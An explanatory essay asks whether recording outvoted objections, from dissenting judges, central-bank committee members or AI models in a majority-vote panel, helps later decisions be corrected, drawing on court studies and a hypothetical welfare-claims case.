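# Does Recording Minority Objections Help Correct Automated Decisions Later?

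## What is a recorded minority objection, and how could it lead to a correction?

When a group decides by majority, a minority objection is a statement by losing members that they disagree, with or without reasons. Judges and members of central-bank committees have long recorded their objections formally, as a vote, a written opinion or both. A formal objection like this is called a dissent. More recently, engineers have built groups of AI models that answer the same question and take the majority's answer as the decision. The losing answer may then be discarded or kept in a record, which can be anything from a bare vote count to a complete machine log. Those who favor keeping it usually hope for a correction, which is a later change to the decision, or to the rule behind it, because somebody judged it wrong.

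In a hypothetical case, a welfare agency has three AI models review each claim for income support. One claimant's bank statement shows a deposit of $4,000. Two of the models count the deposit as income and vote to reject the claim. The third objects because a letter elsewhere in the file shows that an insurer paid the money to repair a burned kitchen, and the agency's rules don't count such payments as income. The agency follows the majority and sends a rejection. A year later the claimant appeals, and a human officer opens the file.

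### Three routes from record to correction

The objection could have worked as an alert on the day of the decision. If the agency's software had sent every split vote to a caseworker before the decision letter went out, the caseworker could have checked the file, found the insurer's letter and approved the claim. The objection would hardly have needed to include reasons, since a flag reading "2–1" would have been enough to prompt the check. But the caseworker would have needed time to review the file and the authority to change the result.

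A year later, an alert no longer helps, because the appeal has already brought the officer to the file, but the content of the objection can still help. If the record contains the third model's reasons and not only its vote, the officer learns in a minute that the deposit has an explanation and where to find it, instead of having to start again. Recorded reasons can also help with more than the single claim. An officer who sees the same argument about insurance money in twenty files has grounds to ask the agency to rewrite its instruction on deposits.

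The remaining possibility is that recording objections prevents errors before the decision, rather than correcting them later. Suppose the agency tells the models that any objection will go to the appeals office with the file. If this makes them trace the source of a deposit before they answer, the two that would have rejected the claim may approve it. The effect is familiar among people, since a majority that expects a colleague to publish its mistake has a reason to check its work. It is hard to observe because, when it succeeds, the vote is unanimous and nobody writes an objection. A researcher could detect it only by comparing groups that know objections are recorded with groups that have no such record.

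Each route to correction requires something different from the record. A log can supply reasons later even if the deciders don't know it exists, but it can deter them only if they do. A published vote count can alert people to the disagreement and perhaps deter the deciders, but it is nearly useless to the officer because it doesn't include the reasons for the objection.

### How the deciding groups work

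Most of what researchers know about recorded objections comes from courts and from committees that set interest rates.

The US federal courts of appeals sit between the trial courts and the Supreme Court. Three judges, chosen at random from the judges of one circuit, hear an ordinary case, and a judge who disagrees with the other two may publish a dissent. The losing party can then ask for en banc review, a rehearing by the circuit's full bench, and any judge of the circuit can also propose one. A majority of the active judges must vote for it. *Signaling and Counter-Signaling in the Judicial Hierarchy*, by Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, reports that this happens in about 1 percent of published decisions. Under the current Rule 40, which the Supreme Court of the United States (2024) adopted, en banc rehearing is "not favored". The petitioner must assert that the panel's decision conflicts with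 an earlier one from the same circuit, another circuit or the Supreme Court, or that the case raises a question of exceptional importance. A dissent is not itself a ground, but it can supply the argument for one. The petition is ordinarily due within 14 days, or 45 in a civil case to which the federal government is a party, so a benefit claimant who waited a year would be too late. En banc review is a closer match than Supreme Court review to the officer who reopens the claim, because it exists in large part to correct errors, while the Supreme Court mostly takes cases to make or modify law.

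Beim and colleagues analyze this arrangement with a mathematical theory that includes both the alert and the deterrent. Cases lie along a line, from facts that plainly favor one outcome to facts that plainly favor the other. The panel's majority and the full court draw the boundary at different points, so they disagree about the cases in between. The full court cannot see where a case lies without reviewing it, which takes effort. A dissent shows that the case is among the disputed ones, though not exactly where it lies, and the full court then decides whether a review is worth the effort. (In the court data, a dissent did raise the chance of review.) The deterrent works because the judges in the majority want to avoid being reversed. In the disputed cases that matter most to the full court and least to the majority, the majority rules as the full court would wish, and in the theory nobody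 dissents.

The Federal Open Market Committee, or FOMC, sets US interest rates, and no higher body rehears its decisions. Twelve people vote: the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board, the president of the New York Reserve Bank, and four of the other eleven regional presidents, who serve one-year turns. The presidents without a vote also attend and join the discussion, according to the Federal Reserve's *About the FOMC*, but the vote count cannot show their disagreement. The committee has held eight regular meetings a year but will soon hold fewer, Ehsan (2026) reports in *Kevin Warsh's Fed Will Vote on Rates Only 7 Times in 2027*. On October 28, 2026, ten members voted to hold the benchmark rate at 3.75 to 4 percent. Governor Lisa Cook and the Cleveland president, Beth Hammack, dissented because they wanted it a quarter of a point higher, as Gioino (2026) reported in *For the first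 time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*. If the majority comes to agree with them, it corrects itself by raising the rate at a later meeting.

In a model panel, several AI models answer the same question, sometimes with discussion, and their answers are combined into one. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) built a panel of three models from different companies and gave each a role, such as an auditor who resists conformity or a challenger who tries unusual lines of thought. Each model first answered alone. In two further rounds, it received the other models' answers, updated its own, and had to say whether it had changed position and why. A majority vote on the final answers decided the panel's answer. Of 1,754 questions, 686 ended in a two-to-one split, and in about a quarter of those the outvoted model was right.

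An AI critic instead looks for faults in another model's output or decision. In the benefit case, a fourth model might read the draft rejection and point out that it doesn't account for the insurer's letter. He and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a similar job. Without access to the correct answer, GPT-4o reviewed each split debate and marked whether the minority had brought new evidence or found a logical error, and whether the majority's argument had gaps. It also scored each side's reasoning from 1 to 5. A small statistical program, not a language model, combined these marks with simpler facts about the debate, such as how many models had switched sides, to estimate the probability that the minority was right. If the probability was above a set threshold, the system adopted the minority's answer, as in the alert route but with a machine as the reviewer.

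### What the record keeps, and who can read it

How much the officer in the benefit case can learn depends on the form of the record.

| Form of record | What it would keep of the benefit case | Who can usually read it |
|---|---|---|
| Vote count | "2–1 to reject" | Anyone who sees the published decision |
| Signed opinion | Which model objected, and its full argument about the insurer's letter | The public, from the day of the decision |
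| Unsigned minority view | The argument, without the model's name | The public |
| Minutes | Someone else's summary of both sides | Members at once, the public after some weeks |
| Delayed transcript | Every exchange, word for word | The public, after years |
| Private log | Every answer in every round, and each change of position | Whoever runs the system |

One institution may use several of these forms for the same objection. The FOMC's October 28 statement named Cook and Hammack and gave the rate they preferred. By law, the Fed must also record the votes and the reasons for each policy action. Its minutes identify any dissenters and summarize their reasons, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of Federal Open Market Committee Meetings*. The public gets the minutes three weeks after a meeting and the transcript after about five years. The long wait helps members speak candidly,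 according to the Federal Reserve's *What are the Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee?* (2017). The same page lists longer waits of eight years at the Bank of England, ten at the Bank of Japan and twenty at the European Central Bank. American Banker's *'We have a task force for that'* reported that the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, has put both minutes and transcripts under review, so the Fed's intervals may change.

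The Reserve Bank of Australia publishes minority objections without naming the members who made them. In July 2025 its *Statement by the Monetary Policy Board* announced an "unattributed record of votes", with the board split six to three over holding its rate at 3.85 percent. The minutes, published two weeks later, gave the minority's case for a cut. According to Newsquawk's (2025) summary, the three put more weight on the risks to growth and cited evidence that inflation was heading for the middle of the target band or lower. A reader can test that argument against later inflation figures, but cannot tell whether the same three people keep being right. The Bank of England does attach names to votes, as MPA's *Why did the RBA decide against cutting interest rates?* pointed out. The review that recommended the Australian practice, quoted in The Adviser, rejected names for fear that they would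 "stifle open and frank discussions" and expose members to lobbying. For similar reasons, the World Trade Organization allows adjudicators in trade disputes to write dissenting opinions only anonymously. *WTO Rulings and the Veil of Anonymity* gives the official purpose as protection from political retribution.

A private log is the fullest kind of record, but it has the fewest readers. The debate logs in *Minority Sentinel* contain each model's stated reason for every change of position, in a form that a program can search. The existence of such a log doesn't give a claimant, or even an appeals officer, access to it. The operator has to choose to keep the log, and decide for how long and who can read it.

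### Marker and cause

An objection is a marker if it tends to accompany errors, and a cause if the correction would not have happened without it. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases decisions with objections are overturned more often.

Split decisions can be overturned more often than unanimous ones even when the objections have no effect, as some invented numbers for the welfare agency show. Of 1,000 rejected claims, 800 are easy and 200 are hard, with missing papers or unclear rules. One model objects in 40 of the easy claims and 100 of the hard ones. The appeals office then re-examines all 1,000 without looking at the votes, and overturns 5 percent of the easy rejections and 25 percent of the hard ones, whether or not a model had objected. It therefore overturns 27 of the 140 split decisions, or 19 percent, and 63 of the 860 unanimous ones, or 7 percent. Deleting every objection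 would not have changed these outcomes. Split decisions are overturned more than twice as often because hard claims are more likely both to draw an objection and to be overturned.

Real courts pose the same problem. Beim and colleagues note that a dissent may indicate a case that is more controversial, important or difficult, any of which could lead a higher court to review it even without the dissent. In court data, "error" covers both technical mistakes and failures to follow the higher court's preferences, so a reversal may mean that the full bench leans the other way politically. Similarly, if the FOMC raises interest rates after a dissent in favor of raising them, the dissenters may have persuaded the others, or all the members may have responded to the same inflation report.

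An objection that serves only as a marker can still lead to corrections if somebody uses it to choose which files to recheck, even if its reasons are no good. If the agency has staff to recheck only 140 of its 1,000 rejections, rechecking the split ones will find 27 wrongful rejections, while rechecking 140 picked at random would find about 13. But an objection to a correct decision is a false alarm, and a well-written one may persuade an officer to overturn a sound rejection.

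Whether a recorded objection helps a single claimant depends on what the officer would have found without it. If the claimant attaches a copy of the insurer's letter to the appeal, the third model's objection makes no difference to the outcome, even though it was right and was kept for a year. If the claimant has lost the letter and does not know why the agency denied the claim, the objection may be the only thing that leads the officer to the right page.

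### Where the comparison with courts and committees is weak

Courts and interest-rate committees are the usual comparison because they have published named dissents for decades, and researchers can check those dissents against later events, such as a reversal or a change in the rate. No public series of this kind exists for automated decisions. The comparison also fails in at least three ways.

Many automated decisions cannot be appealed. When a fraud filter blocks a payment, or a screening program ranks a job application too low to reach a recruiter, the person affected may have no way to request a hearing and may never learn that software made the decision. Unless someone reopens the case or the operator audits its own files, no one will read the stored reasons, and the recorded objection can help only as an alert or a deterrent.

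Models also have more in common than judges do. Today's language models learn from similar text and so tend to make the same mistakes, as He and colleagues stress. When all three models make the same mistake, there is no objection to record.

The deterrent in Beim and colleagues' theory depends on reversal harming the majority, but reversal doesn't harm a model, which has no career. Nor can anyone lobby a model or deny it a promotion, so the Australian argument for hiding names loses most of its force. A deterrent would have to work differently. Developers could train models on the decisions that appeals officers overturned, or the instructions could mention the record, though experiments would have to show whether that changes the answers. The record could still influence the people who run the panel, because they do have careers. A manager who knows that every two-to-one rejection will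 reach the appeals office with the objection attached has a reason to send those claims to a caseworker first.

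## Do dissents get wrong court decisions reviewed and reversed?

Full benches of the US courts of appeals rehear decisions with a dissent far more often than unanimous ones, and they reverse most of the decisions they rehear. But most decisions with a dissent are never reheard, and the full court would probably have reheard some of the others even without the dissent.

Dissenting burdens the judge who does it. *The Judicial Voice on the Courts of Appeals* (Larsen and Devins, 2026), which draws on interviews with more than twenty-five appeals judges, reports a dissent rate of 2.7 percent in these courts, compared with 57.4 percent in the Supreme Court. The average appeals judge took part in about 365 decisions in 2018, and writing a dissent adds to that workload. It also makes more work for colleagues, since the majority's author usually responds and the majority opinion grows by about a fifth.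 Dissenting also strains relations with judges whose votes the dissenter will need on another panel.

Any count of published dissents misses those that judges withdraw in exchange for a concession. Several judges told Larsen and Devins that a colleague will sometimes withdraw a dissent in return for a change to the majority opinion. The majority may instead agree to leave its decision unpublished, so that it sets no precedent. That doesn't help the party who lost, and it may make further review less likely. Judge Jerry Smith of the Fifth Circuit has accused colleagues of leaving a decision unpublished to discourage en banc review.

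### How a dissent informs the full court

In *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy* (2014), Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec work out the mathematics of dissent as an alert and a deterrent. In one of their examples, judges differ over how intrusive a police search must be before they call it unreasonable, which is the liberal outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that intrusiveness runs from 0 to 100. The full court accepts searches up to 80, while a more liberal panel majority would prefer to accept them only up to 20. The events then run in this order:

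1. The panel's judges learn the facts from the briefs and the oral argument.
2. The majority rules that the search was reasonable or unreasonable.
3. The remaining judge decides whether to dissent, which costs effort.
4. The full court sees the ruling and any dissent, but not the facts. It knows how much a rehearing would cost in time, which the panel can only guess, and it decides whether to review.
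5. If it reviews, it learns the facts and upholds or reverses. A reversal harms the majority's reputation, and some of the harm falls on the dissenter as a member of the same court.

If this majority accepts a search, the full court has no reason to look further, because it would accept the search too. It has something to gain only when the majority rules a search unreasonable. The milder the search, the worse that ruling is in the full court's eyes. With *H* for the full court's limit (here 80) and *x* for the intrusiveness of the search, reversing a wrong ruling is worth *H* − *x*. After a dissent, the expected gain from review is

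*H* − (average *x* in the cases where this judge dissents).

Without a dissent, the ruling may well be correct and the review a waste of time, so the expected gain is smaller:

(probability that the ruling is wrong) × (*H* − average *x* in the wrong rulings without a dissent).

Suppose the majority, wary of reversal, rules only against searches above 40, and cases are spread evenly along the scale. A judge who dissents only when the search lies between 40 and 50 objects to cases that average 45, so the full court expects to gain 80 − 45 = 35. For a judge who dissents whenever the search lies between 40 and 80, the average is 60 and the expected gain is 20. If a rehearing is worth the effort only when the expected gain exceeds 30, the full court will act on the dissent of the judge who dissents less often and ignore the other's, even though both judges are right every time by the full court's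 standard.

In this model, judges never dissent from correct decisions. The full court discovers the facts when it reviews a case, so a judge gains nothing by dissenting from a ruling that the court would uphold. Frequent dissents are weaker evidence of serious error because some of them respond to slight errors. If judges also dissented from correct decisions, a dissent would be even weaker evidence.

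A judge deciding whether to dissent also weighs the expected gain against the effort of writing. The expected gain is the difference between the benefit of a reversal and the judge's share of the embarrassment, multiplied by how much a dissent would raise the chance of review. A judge who expects the full court to ignore the dissent, or to take up the case anyway, doesn't write one.

### Why more dissent can mean less compliance

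The majority has to decide how much risk to run. Let *L* be its own preferred limit, *q* the chance of review and *ε* the cost of being reversed. It rules as it likes when

(1 − *q*)(*x* − *L*) > *qε*.

The left side is the value to the majority of getting its way if no review comes, and the right side is the expected loss from reversal. Suppose *L* and *ε* are both 20. If a dissent would bring a 50 percent chance of review, the majority gives way on every search below 40 that would draw a dissent. If the chance is 20 percent, it gives way only on those below 25.

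If the third judge gradually becomes more willing to dissent, starting with the worst errors, nothing changes at first, because the majority already avoids those errors for fear that the full court will review the case even without a dissent. As the judge becomes more willing still, the majority begins to give way in the cases that would draw a dissent, so it complies more often and nobody dissents.

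But a judge who dissents too often deters the majority less. Because the full court may be too busy to act, the majority would risk reversal in some cases even if the full court knew every fact. Dissenting in those cases cannot deter the majority and only makes the average dissent a sign of a milder error, so the full court responds to dissents less often. The majority then starts to risk reversal in cases where it used to comply. It still complies more than it would with no potential dissenter on the panel, but less than it did when the judge dissented in fewer cases.

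In the model, then, dissents appear only above the ceiling, and a panel records none whether the threat of dissent works as well as it can or has no effect.

A judge who shares the full court's views exactly would also dissent more often than is good for the full court. When this judge decides whether to dissent, the majority has already ruled and only the present case is at stake, so the judge ignores how each additional dissent weakens the threat of dissent in later cases. Beim and colleagues suggest that reputation might help, if judges could become known for dissenting only from egregious rulings. Judges also worry about dissenting too often. Ruth Bader Ginsburg warned in 1990 of the "danger of crying wolf too often", and Judge Diane Wood, whom Larsen and Devins quote, wrote that a judge "branded as a frequent complainer" loses credibility.

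It is unknown whether real appeals courts have passed the point where more dissent lowers compliance, partly because compliance is hard to measure. Larsen and Devins found a steady but undramatic rise since 2005 in the share of published cases with a dissent or a concurrence (a separate opinion that agrees with the result). If judges have become more willing to object to small errors, then under the model each dissent now carries less weight. But the rise could also come from larger disagreements on panels, in which case dissents need not carry less weight. The model also assumes that the law is clear and the ruling is a simple yes or no, so it leaves out the bargaining over wording that judges described in the interviews.

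### The test on 5,589 decisions

A random sample of appeals decisions would contain almost no rehearings. For their 2016 test, Beim and colleagues therefore combined a random sample of published decisions from 1986 to 2002 with every panel decision they could find from those years that a full court had voted to rehear. The random sample came from an existing database that holds thirty decisions per circuit for each year. After dropping cases with missing data, they had 5,589 decisions, of which full courts had agreed to rehear 792. They weighted the cases so that rehearings counted for about 1 percent of the total, as they do in reality.

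They inferred each judge's ideology from the politicians behind the appointment. If one senator from the judge's home state belonged to the president's party, the judge received that senator's score on a liberal-to-conservative scale. If both did, the judge received their average, and if neither did, the president's score. They used the middle score among a circuit's active judges to represent the full court, and the middle score on the panel to represent the majority. The potential whistleblower was the most conservative judge on a panel more liberal than its circuit, or the most liberal judge on a panel more conservative than its circuit, whether or not that judge dissented. These scores are rough and can rank two judges from the same party in the wrong order.

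The theory applies to what Beim and colleagues call suspicious decisions, in which the panel ruled in the direction of its own lean. A liberal ruling is suspicious if it comes from a panel more liberal than its circuit. For these decisions, the estimated chance of en banc review was as follows:

| Distance between panel and full court | Unanimous decision | Whistleblower dissents |
|---|---|---|
| Largest in the data | 5% | 51% |
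| Larger than for about three-quarters of panels | 0.7% | 11% |
| None | 0.3% | 4% |

A dissent thus added about 46 percentage points when the panel and full court were as far apart as they ever were, and about 3 points when they had the same score (the table's figures are rounded). The larger figure describes panels at the extreme edge of the data, and the 95 percent confidence interval around the 51 percent estimate runs from 28 to 71. For about three-quarters of panels, a dissent added roughly ten points or fewer. That is still a large effect relative to a base rate of 1 percent, but the full court typically declined to rehear the decision even after a dissent.

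### Why an unexpected objection carries more weight

Review was also more likely when the dissenter's score was closer to the majority's. The chance of review was 17 percent when the two scores were the same and 3 percent at the largest gap in the data.

When a liberal panel rules for a defendant in a conservative circuit, what the full court can learn from a dissent depends on who wrote it. A very conservative judge would object to almost any liberal ruling, so the full court can infer from this judge's dissent that it would disagree with the ruling, but not how strongly. A moderately liberal judge, like the one in the search example who dissents only between 40 and 50, accepts most liberal rulings and objects only when the facts point strongly the other way. The full court can therefore infer from this judge's dissent that it would disagree strongly. Beim and colleagues compare this to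 newspaper endorsements. Chiang and Knight (2011) found that endorsements swayed readers more when a paper endorsed a candidate from the party it usually opposed.

The absence of a dissent should be informative for the same reason. If even a conservative judge joins a liberal ruling, a conservative full court can be fairly confident that the ruling is acceptable. The data fit this prediction, but the effect was too small to matter in practice, because an average panel's ruling already had less than a 1 percent chance of review when no judge dissented.

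A similar comparison could be useful in the welfare agency. If one of its three models votes to reject nine claims in ten, its objection to a rejection deserves more attention than one from a model that approves nearly everything. An officer who sees only "2–1" cannot tell these objections apart, so the record would have to identify the dissenting model and show how it usually votes.

### What the full courts reversed

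Of the 792 cases, 772 ended in a decision by the full court, which reversed the panel in 68 percent of them. For unanimous suspicious decisions, the estimated chance of reversal after review was 82 percent when the panel was farthest from the full court and 56 percent when the two had the same score. Across nearly the whole range of distances, a reviewed decision was more likely to be reversed if the whistleblower had dissented. Under the theory, full courts should reverse every such decision they review, but they upheld some.

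The reversal rates apply only to cases that the full court chose to rehear. Many judges presumably vote to rehear a case because they already doubt the ruling. The 68 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of how many unreviewed decisions, with or without a dissent, were wrong.

A reversal in Beim and colleagues' study does not necessarily mean that the panel was wrong. Full courts usually withdraw the panel's decision when they agree to rehear a case, so the researchers could not look up whether the full court had reversed it. Instead, they counted a reversal when the panel's outcome was liberal and the full court's was conservative, or the other way round. A reversal counted this way could mean that the panel overlooked a clause in a statute, or that it read the statute correctly but more broadly than the full court would like.

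The effect of a dissent was largest when the panel and the full court were furthest apart politically, so these results are better evidence that dissents help the full court impose its own view of the law than that they help it find mistakes. An appeals system may be meant to let the full court do this, since it has the authority to settle the circuit's law. The benefit case is different because the agency's rules already determine the insurance payment.

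### Do judges dissent in order to trigger a review?

Hettinger, Lindquist and Martinek (2004), in *Comparing Attitudinal and Strategic Accounts of Dissenting Behavior*, compared two explanations of why judges dissent. The strategic explanation is that judges consider whether the full court would step in and give them the outcome they want. The attitudinal explanation, that judges dissent because they disagree ideologically with the judge who wrote the majority opinion, fit the dissents better. Blackstone and Collins (2014), in a study that Beim and colleagues call comprehensive, found instead that judges do use dissents in certain situations to signal that a decision deserves the full court's attention.

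The findings conflict less than they seem to. Earlier strategic accounts held that the judge closest to the full court is the most likely to dissent. Beim and colleagues point out that in their 2014 model, the likelihood of dissent keeps rising as a judge moves further from the majority, even past the full court's position. Evidence that distance from the majority drives dissent is therefore compatible with their theory. However, judges also dissent from rulings that the full court would uphold, which is incompatible with it. Some want to state a conviction, and others hope to persuade a later court or to attract a promotion.

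However, a recorded dissent can be useful whatever the judge's motive. A moderately liberal judge who dissents from a liberal ruling out of conviction, without thinking about the full court, still gives that court a reason to review the ruling.

### Did the dissents cause the reviews?

The strongest argument that dissents had an effect rests on how courts form panels. If judges join panels at random, judges of every political leaning hear much the same mix of cases. Beim and colleagues reason that if a dissent merely accompanied important or difficult cases, the dissenter's identity should not matter much. It mattered a good deal, so they conclude that at least some of the effect comes from the dissent itself.

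This argument has a gap because judges choose whether to dissent, even if they are assigned to cases at random. According to the theory, an ally of the majority dissents only when the error is severe. In those cases the losing party also has an unusually strong petition for rehearing, and the full court might recognize the error from the petition alone. Dissents by allies would then precede more reviews than dissents by opponents, as they did in the data, even if no judge on the full court had read the dissents.

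Beim and colleagues partly answered this objection by looking at decisions that went against the panel's own lean, such as a conservative ruling by a panel more liberal than its circuit. A whistleblower's dissent from such a ruling still raised the chance of review, but how close the dissenter was ideologically to the majority made no difference. If an ally's dissent simply marked difficult or important cases, closeness should have mattered here too. The check does not show whether the full court learned of a severe error from the dissent or from the petition.

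Other results from the same study fit the theory less well. In the theory, only one judge on each panel has a reason to alert the full court, yet a dissent by a different judge multiplied the odds of review by about twelve in the main statistical model. Some of these judges may be whistleblowers whom the ideology scores misidentified. About a third of the rehearings were of decisions that were not suspicious, which the full court never reviews in the theory. An earlier study by Giles, Walker and Zorn (2006) found that dissents raised the chance of review but had no additional effect when the panel had ruled against the preferences of the circuit's majority. These findings suggest that a dissent often attracts attention, or accompanies a case that would attract it anyway, without revealing the kind of error the theory is about.

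The assumption that panels are assigned at random is also in doubt. Chilton and Levy (2015), in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, compared the distribution of Republican appointees on more than 10,000 panels that sat between September 2008 and August 2013 with the distribution on over a billion simulated random panels. They concluded with about 97 percent confidence that chance alone could not explain the differences. They suspected nothing improper, since courts have to work around vacations, recusals and the preferences of senior judges. Levy argues in *Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals* that departures from random assignment can be justified. Chilton and Levy's data begin six years after the en banc study's data end, and only some circuits showed the problem, so the finding weakens the causal argument without refuting it.

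A cleaner test would hide the dissent from randomly chosen judges among those voting on the rehearing, and leave the petition unchanged. Courts could hardly do this with a published opinion, but a welfare agency could easily show the third model's objection to a random half of its appeals officers. It could then compare how often each half overturned rejections and how often those reversals were correct.

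## Do old dissents persuade later courts to change the law?

Even if a dissent does not lead to a rehearing, it remains in print, and a later court may adopt it. Most of the evidence about this comes from the US Supreme Court, which can overrule its own precedents, the earlier decisions that courts follow in similar cases. Its majorities have explicitly adopted old dissents, but rarely, and usually only after new justices have replaced members of the original majority.

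### How often later majorities use a dissent

In *How to Lose Cases and Influence People*, Hinkle and Nelson (2017) searched the Court's majority opinions for citations of 5,795 dissents written from 1937 to 2014. According to SCOTUSblog's *Academic highlight*, 923 of these dissents, or 16 percent, later received at least one non-negative citation from a majority. This figure overstates success, since a majority can cite a dissent for a historical fact without agreeing with it. But it also misses some influence, because justices sometimes borrow an argument without credit and the newest dissents had had little time to attract citations.

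Smelcer (2015), in *The Evolution of Dissent in the United States Supreme Court*, studied decisions that overruled an earlier one, where the majority was most likely to cite an old dissent. She paired each overruling majority opinion with each dissent from the overruled case, and analyzed 180 pairs in which both decisions came after 1945. Even in these cases, the later majority cited the dissent only about 40 percent of the time. She classed 46 of the citations as positive, 26 as neutral and 2 as negative. The majority adopted the dissent's reasoning at least 15 times, at least 9 of them explicitly. For example, in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), which struck down state sodomy laws and overruled *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), Justice Anthony Kennedy quoted Justice John Paul Stevens's dissent from *Bowers* and wrote that Stevens's analysis "should have been controlling".

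Nobody appears to have counted how many dissents later courts have vindicated, but the two studies allow a rough estimate. Dividing Smelcer's 180 pairs by Hinkle and Nelson's 5,795 dissents suggests that the Court eventually overruled the decision in about 3 percent of cases, and adopted the dissent's reasoning when it overruled in about 0.3 percent. The two studies' periods don't match exactly. A dissent's position can also win without an overruling, because later majorities can narrow a precedent until little of it remains and Congress can rewrite a statute that the Court has interpreted. The share of dissents whose position eventually won is therefore probably above 3 percent. For dissents that a later majority openly relied on, 16 percent is a generous upper limit.

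In Smelcer's data, the longest time before the Court overruled a decision after a dissent was 59 years, and the shortest was one year, which was the case for five dissents.

### What makes a dissent memorable or useful

Hinkle and Nelson reasoned that a dissent has to be remembered before a later justice can use it. They counted emotional words with a standard text-analysis program, which they adjusted because a word like "complaint" carries no emotion in a courtroom. They also counted distinctive words, those in the rarest tenth of the relevant vocabulary. One was "umbrella", which Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg used in 2013 when she compared striking down part of the Voting Rights Act to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm. Dissents with more negative emotion and more distinctive words received more citations from later majorities. Positive emotion made no detectable difference, and neither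 did ending with "I dissent" instead of "I respectfully dissent".

The main example is Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's 1983 dissent in *City of Akron*, which proposed that states could restrict abortion as long as they did not place an "undue burden" on women. The dissent contained 55 negative words and 126 distinctive ones, against averages of 27 and 31, though long opinions tend to score high on both counts. In 1992 the Court adopted the undue-burden test in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. But O'Connor was one of the three justices who wrote the controlling opinion in *Casey*, and she would have remembered her own idea however the dissent was worded.

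Smelcer measured quality instead, by how readable a dissent was and how well it drew on existing precedents. Better dissents were more likely to receive a citation and a discussion from the overruling majority. Her mathematical theory offers a reason. A majority that announces a new rule expects other courts to pull it in their own direction as they apply it, and a clear, well-supported opinion leaves them less room. Let *D* be the expected pull and *Q* the quality of the old dissent, from 0 to 1. If the majority adopts the dissent and writes an equally good opinion of its own, the rule drifts by

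*D* × (1 − *Q*).

With a pull of 4, a dissent of quality 0.9 leaves a drift of 0.4, and one of quality 0.3 leaves a drift of 2.8. But a well-argued dissent is also harder to bend. If the majority wants a rule at some distance from the dissent's, it pays a cost of

*Q* × (distance)².

At a distance of 2, that cost is 3.6 for the better dissent and 1.2 for the worse one. In this theory, a strong dissent appeals most to a court that already wants roughly the same rule, while a court that wants a milder one may prefer to start afresh.

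Dissents can also affect the majority in the same case. Corley and Ward (2020) found in *Intracourt dialogue* that majority opinions were more likely to cite and discuss a dissent if it had a negative tone, cited many Supreme Court precedents, or had support from an ideologically mixed group of justices. The last result resembles the appeals court finding that a dissent by an ally of the majority had more influence. In *When Dissents Matter*, Corley, Steigerwalt and Ward conclude from the justices' private papers and published opinions that majorities respond to dissents that threaten their opinions, and that careful arguments can persuade them.

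A citation is weak evidence of persuasion, though. The historian Melvin Urofsky believes that Justice Antonin Scalia's attacking style won attention but made his dissents less persuasive, according to a review from Chicago-Kent College of Law. Yet Feldman found in *Empirical SCOTUS* that majorities in the 2016 to 2018 terms cited Scalia's separate opinions more than anyone else's. Both can be true if most of the citations came from justices who already agreed with him, though not all of them did. Justice Elena Kagan, a liberal, cited Scalia's dissents seven times, more than any other justice cited a single colleague's dissents.

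### Do split decisions fall sooner?

In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), the Court overruled two recent decisions that had limited what juries could hear about a murder victim when considering a death sentence. Chief Justice William Rehnquist noted that both had been decided "by the narrowest of margins, over spirited dissents". If close decisions are generally more likely to be overruled, later judges could use the vote count alone to decide where to look for errors.

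The best available test does not support the idea that old dissents persuade later courts to change the law. In *The Decision to Depart (or Not) from Constitutional Precedent*, Epstein, Landes and Liptak (2015) searched the briefs in 628 cases from the 2005 to 2013 terms and found 558 instances in which a brief attacked a precedent or defended one against attack. The Court departed from the precedent in 154 of these instances by overruling, criticizing, limiting or distinguishing it (holding that it did not apply to the facts). Only 22 of the 154 were formal overrulings. A one-vote margin, unanimity and the number of dissents in the original decision had no significant effect on whether the Court departed from a precedent or overruled it.

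Criticism by other courts mattered much more. Epstein and colleagues calculated what share of the court opinions discussing a precedent in the year before the Supreme Court's ruling treated it negatively. The estimated chance that the Court would depart from the precedent was 22 percent if none did, about 36 percent if 17 percent did (the average), and 90 percent if 89 percent did (the highest share in the data). The chance was also higher for precedents that lawyers had already attacked before the same Court, at 52 percent compared with 36 percent for the rest.

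Concurrences in the original case also predicted departures. The chance of a departure was 32 percent for a precedent with no concurrences and 44 percent for one with three. A concurrence that accepts the result but rejects the reasoning may be a better sign of weak reasoning than a dissent. Feldman also found that majorities in the 2016 to 2018 terms cited earlier concurrences 111 times and dissents 83 times. Two models may both vote to reject a claim for incompatible reasons, and a welfare agency that stored only the outvoted model's reasons would have no record of that disagreement.

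The null result for dissents has two weaknesses. First, lawyers choose which precedents to attack. If they attack close decisions readily, but unanimous ones only when they have an unusually good argument, both kinds could survive challenges equally often even though close decisions are more vulnerable overall. Second, a dissent may have its effect through lower courts' criticism of the precedent. Smelcer suggests that lower courts can use a dissent's arguments to limit a precedent they dislike. A statistical model that holds their criticism constant would then attribute the effect entirely to the criticism, and the dissent would appear to have none.

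A close vote does not seem to make lower courts neglect a precedent. *The Salience and Longevity of Judicial Precedent* (Rosenthal and Yoon, 2020) followed Supreme Court decisions from 1946 to 1998 for twenty years each and found that the number of dissenters had no significant effect on how often federal courts cited the majority opinion. Citation counts measure how often courts use a precedent rather than whether it survives, since a court can cite a precedent to criticize it.

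Lists of overruled cases cannot show whether split decisions are overruled sooner, because they leave out the precedents that survived. Finding that 70 percent of overruled decisions were split would not link dissent to overruling if 70 percent of all decisions were split. Unanimous decisions can be overruled too. *Chevron* (1984), which told courts to defer to federal agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, had no dissent, and the Court overruled it in 2024. Present evidence gives no good reason to think that split decisions are overruled sooner.

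### New justices or old arguments?

Dissenting in *Payne*, Justice Thurgood Marshall complained that neither the law nor the facts had changed in four years: "Only the personnel of this Court did." The votes support his claim. The four justices who dissented from the first of the overruled decisions, in 1987, all voted to overrule it in 1991. The three remaining members of the 1987 majority voted to keep it, and the successors of the two who had retired voted to overrule it. Rehnquist's opinion drew on one of the 1987 dissents, but that dissent had not changed the vote of any remaining member of the 1987 majority.

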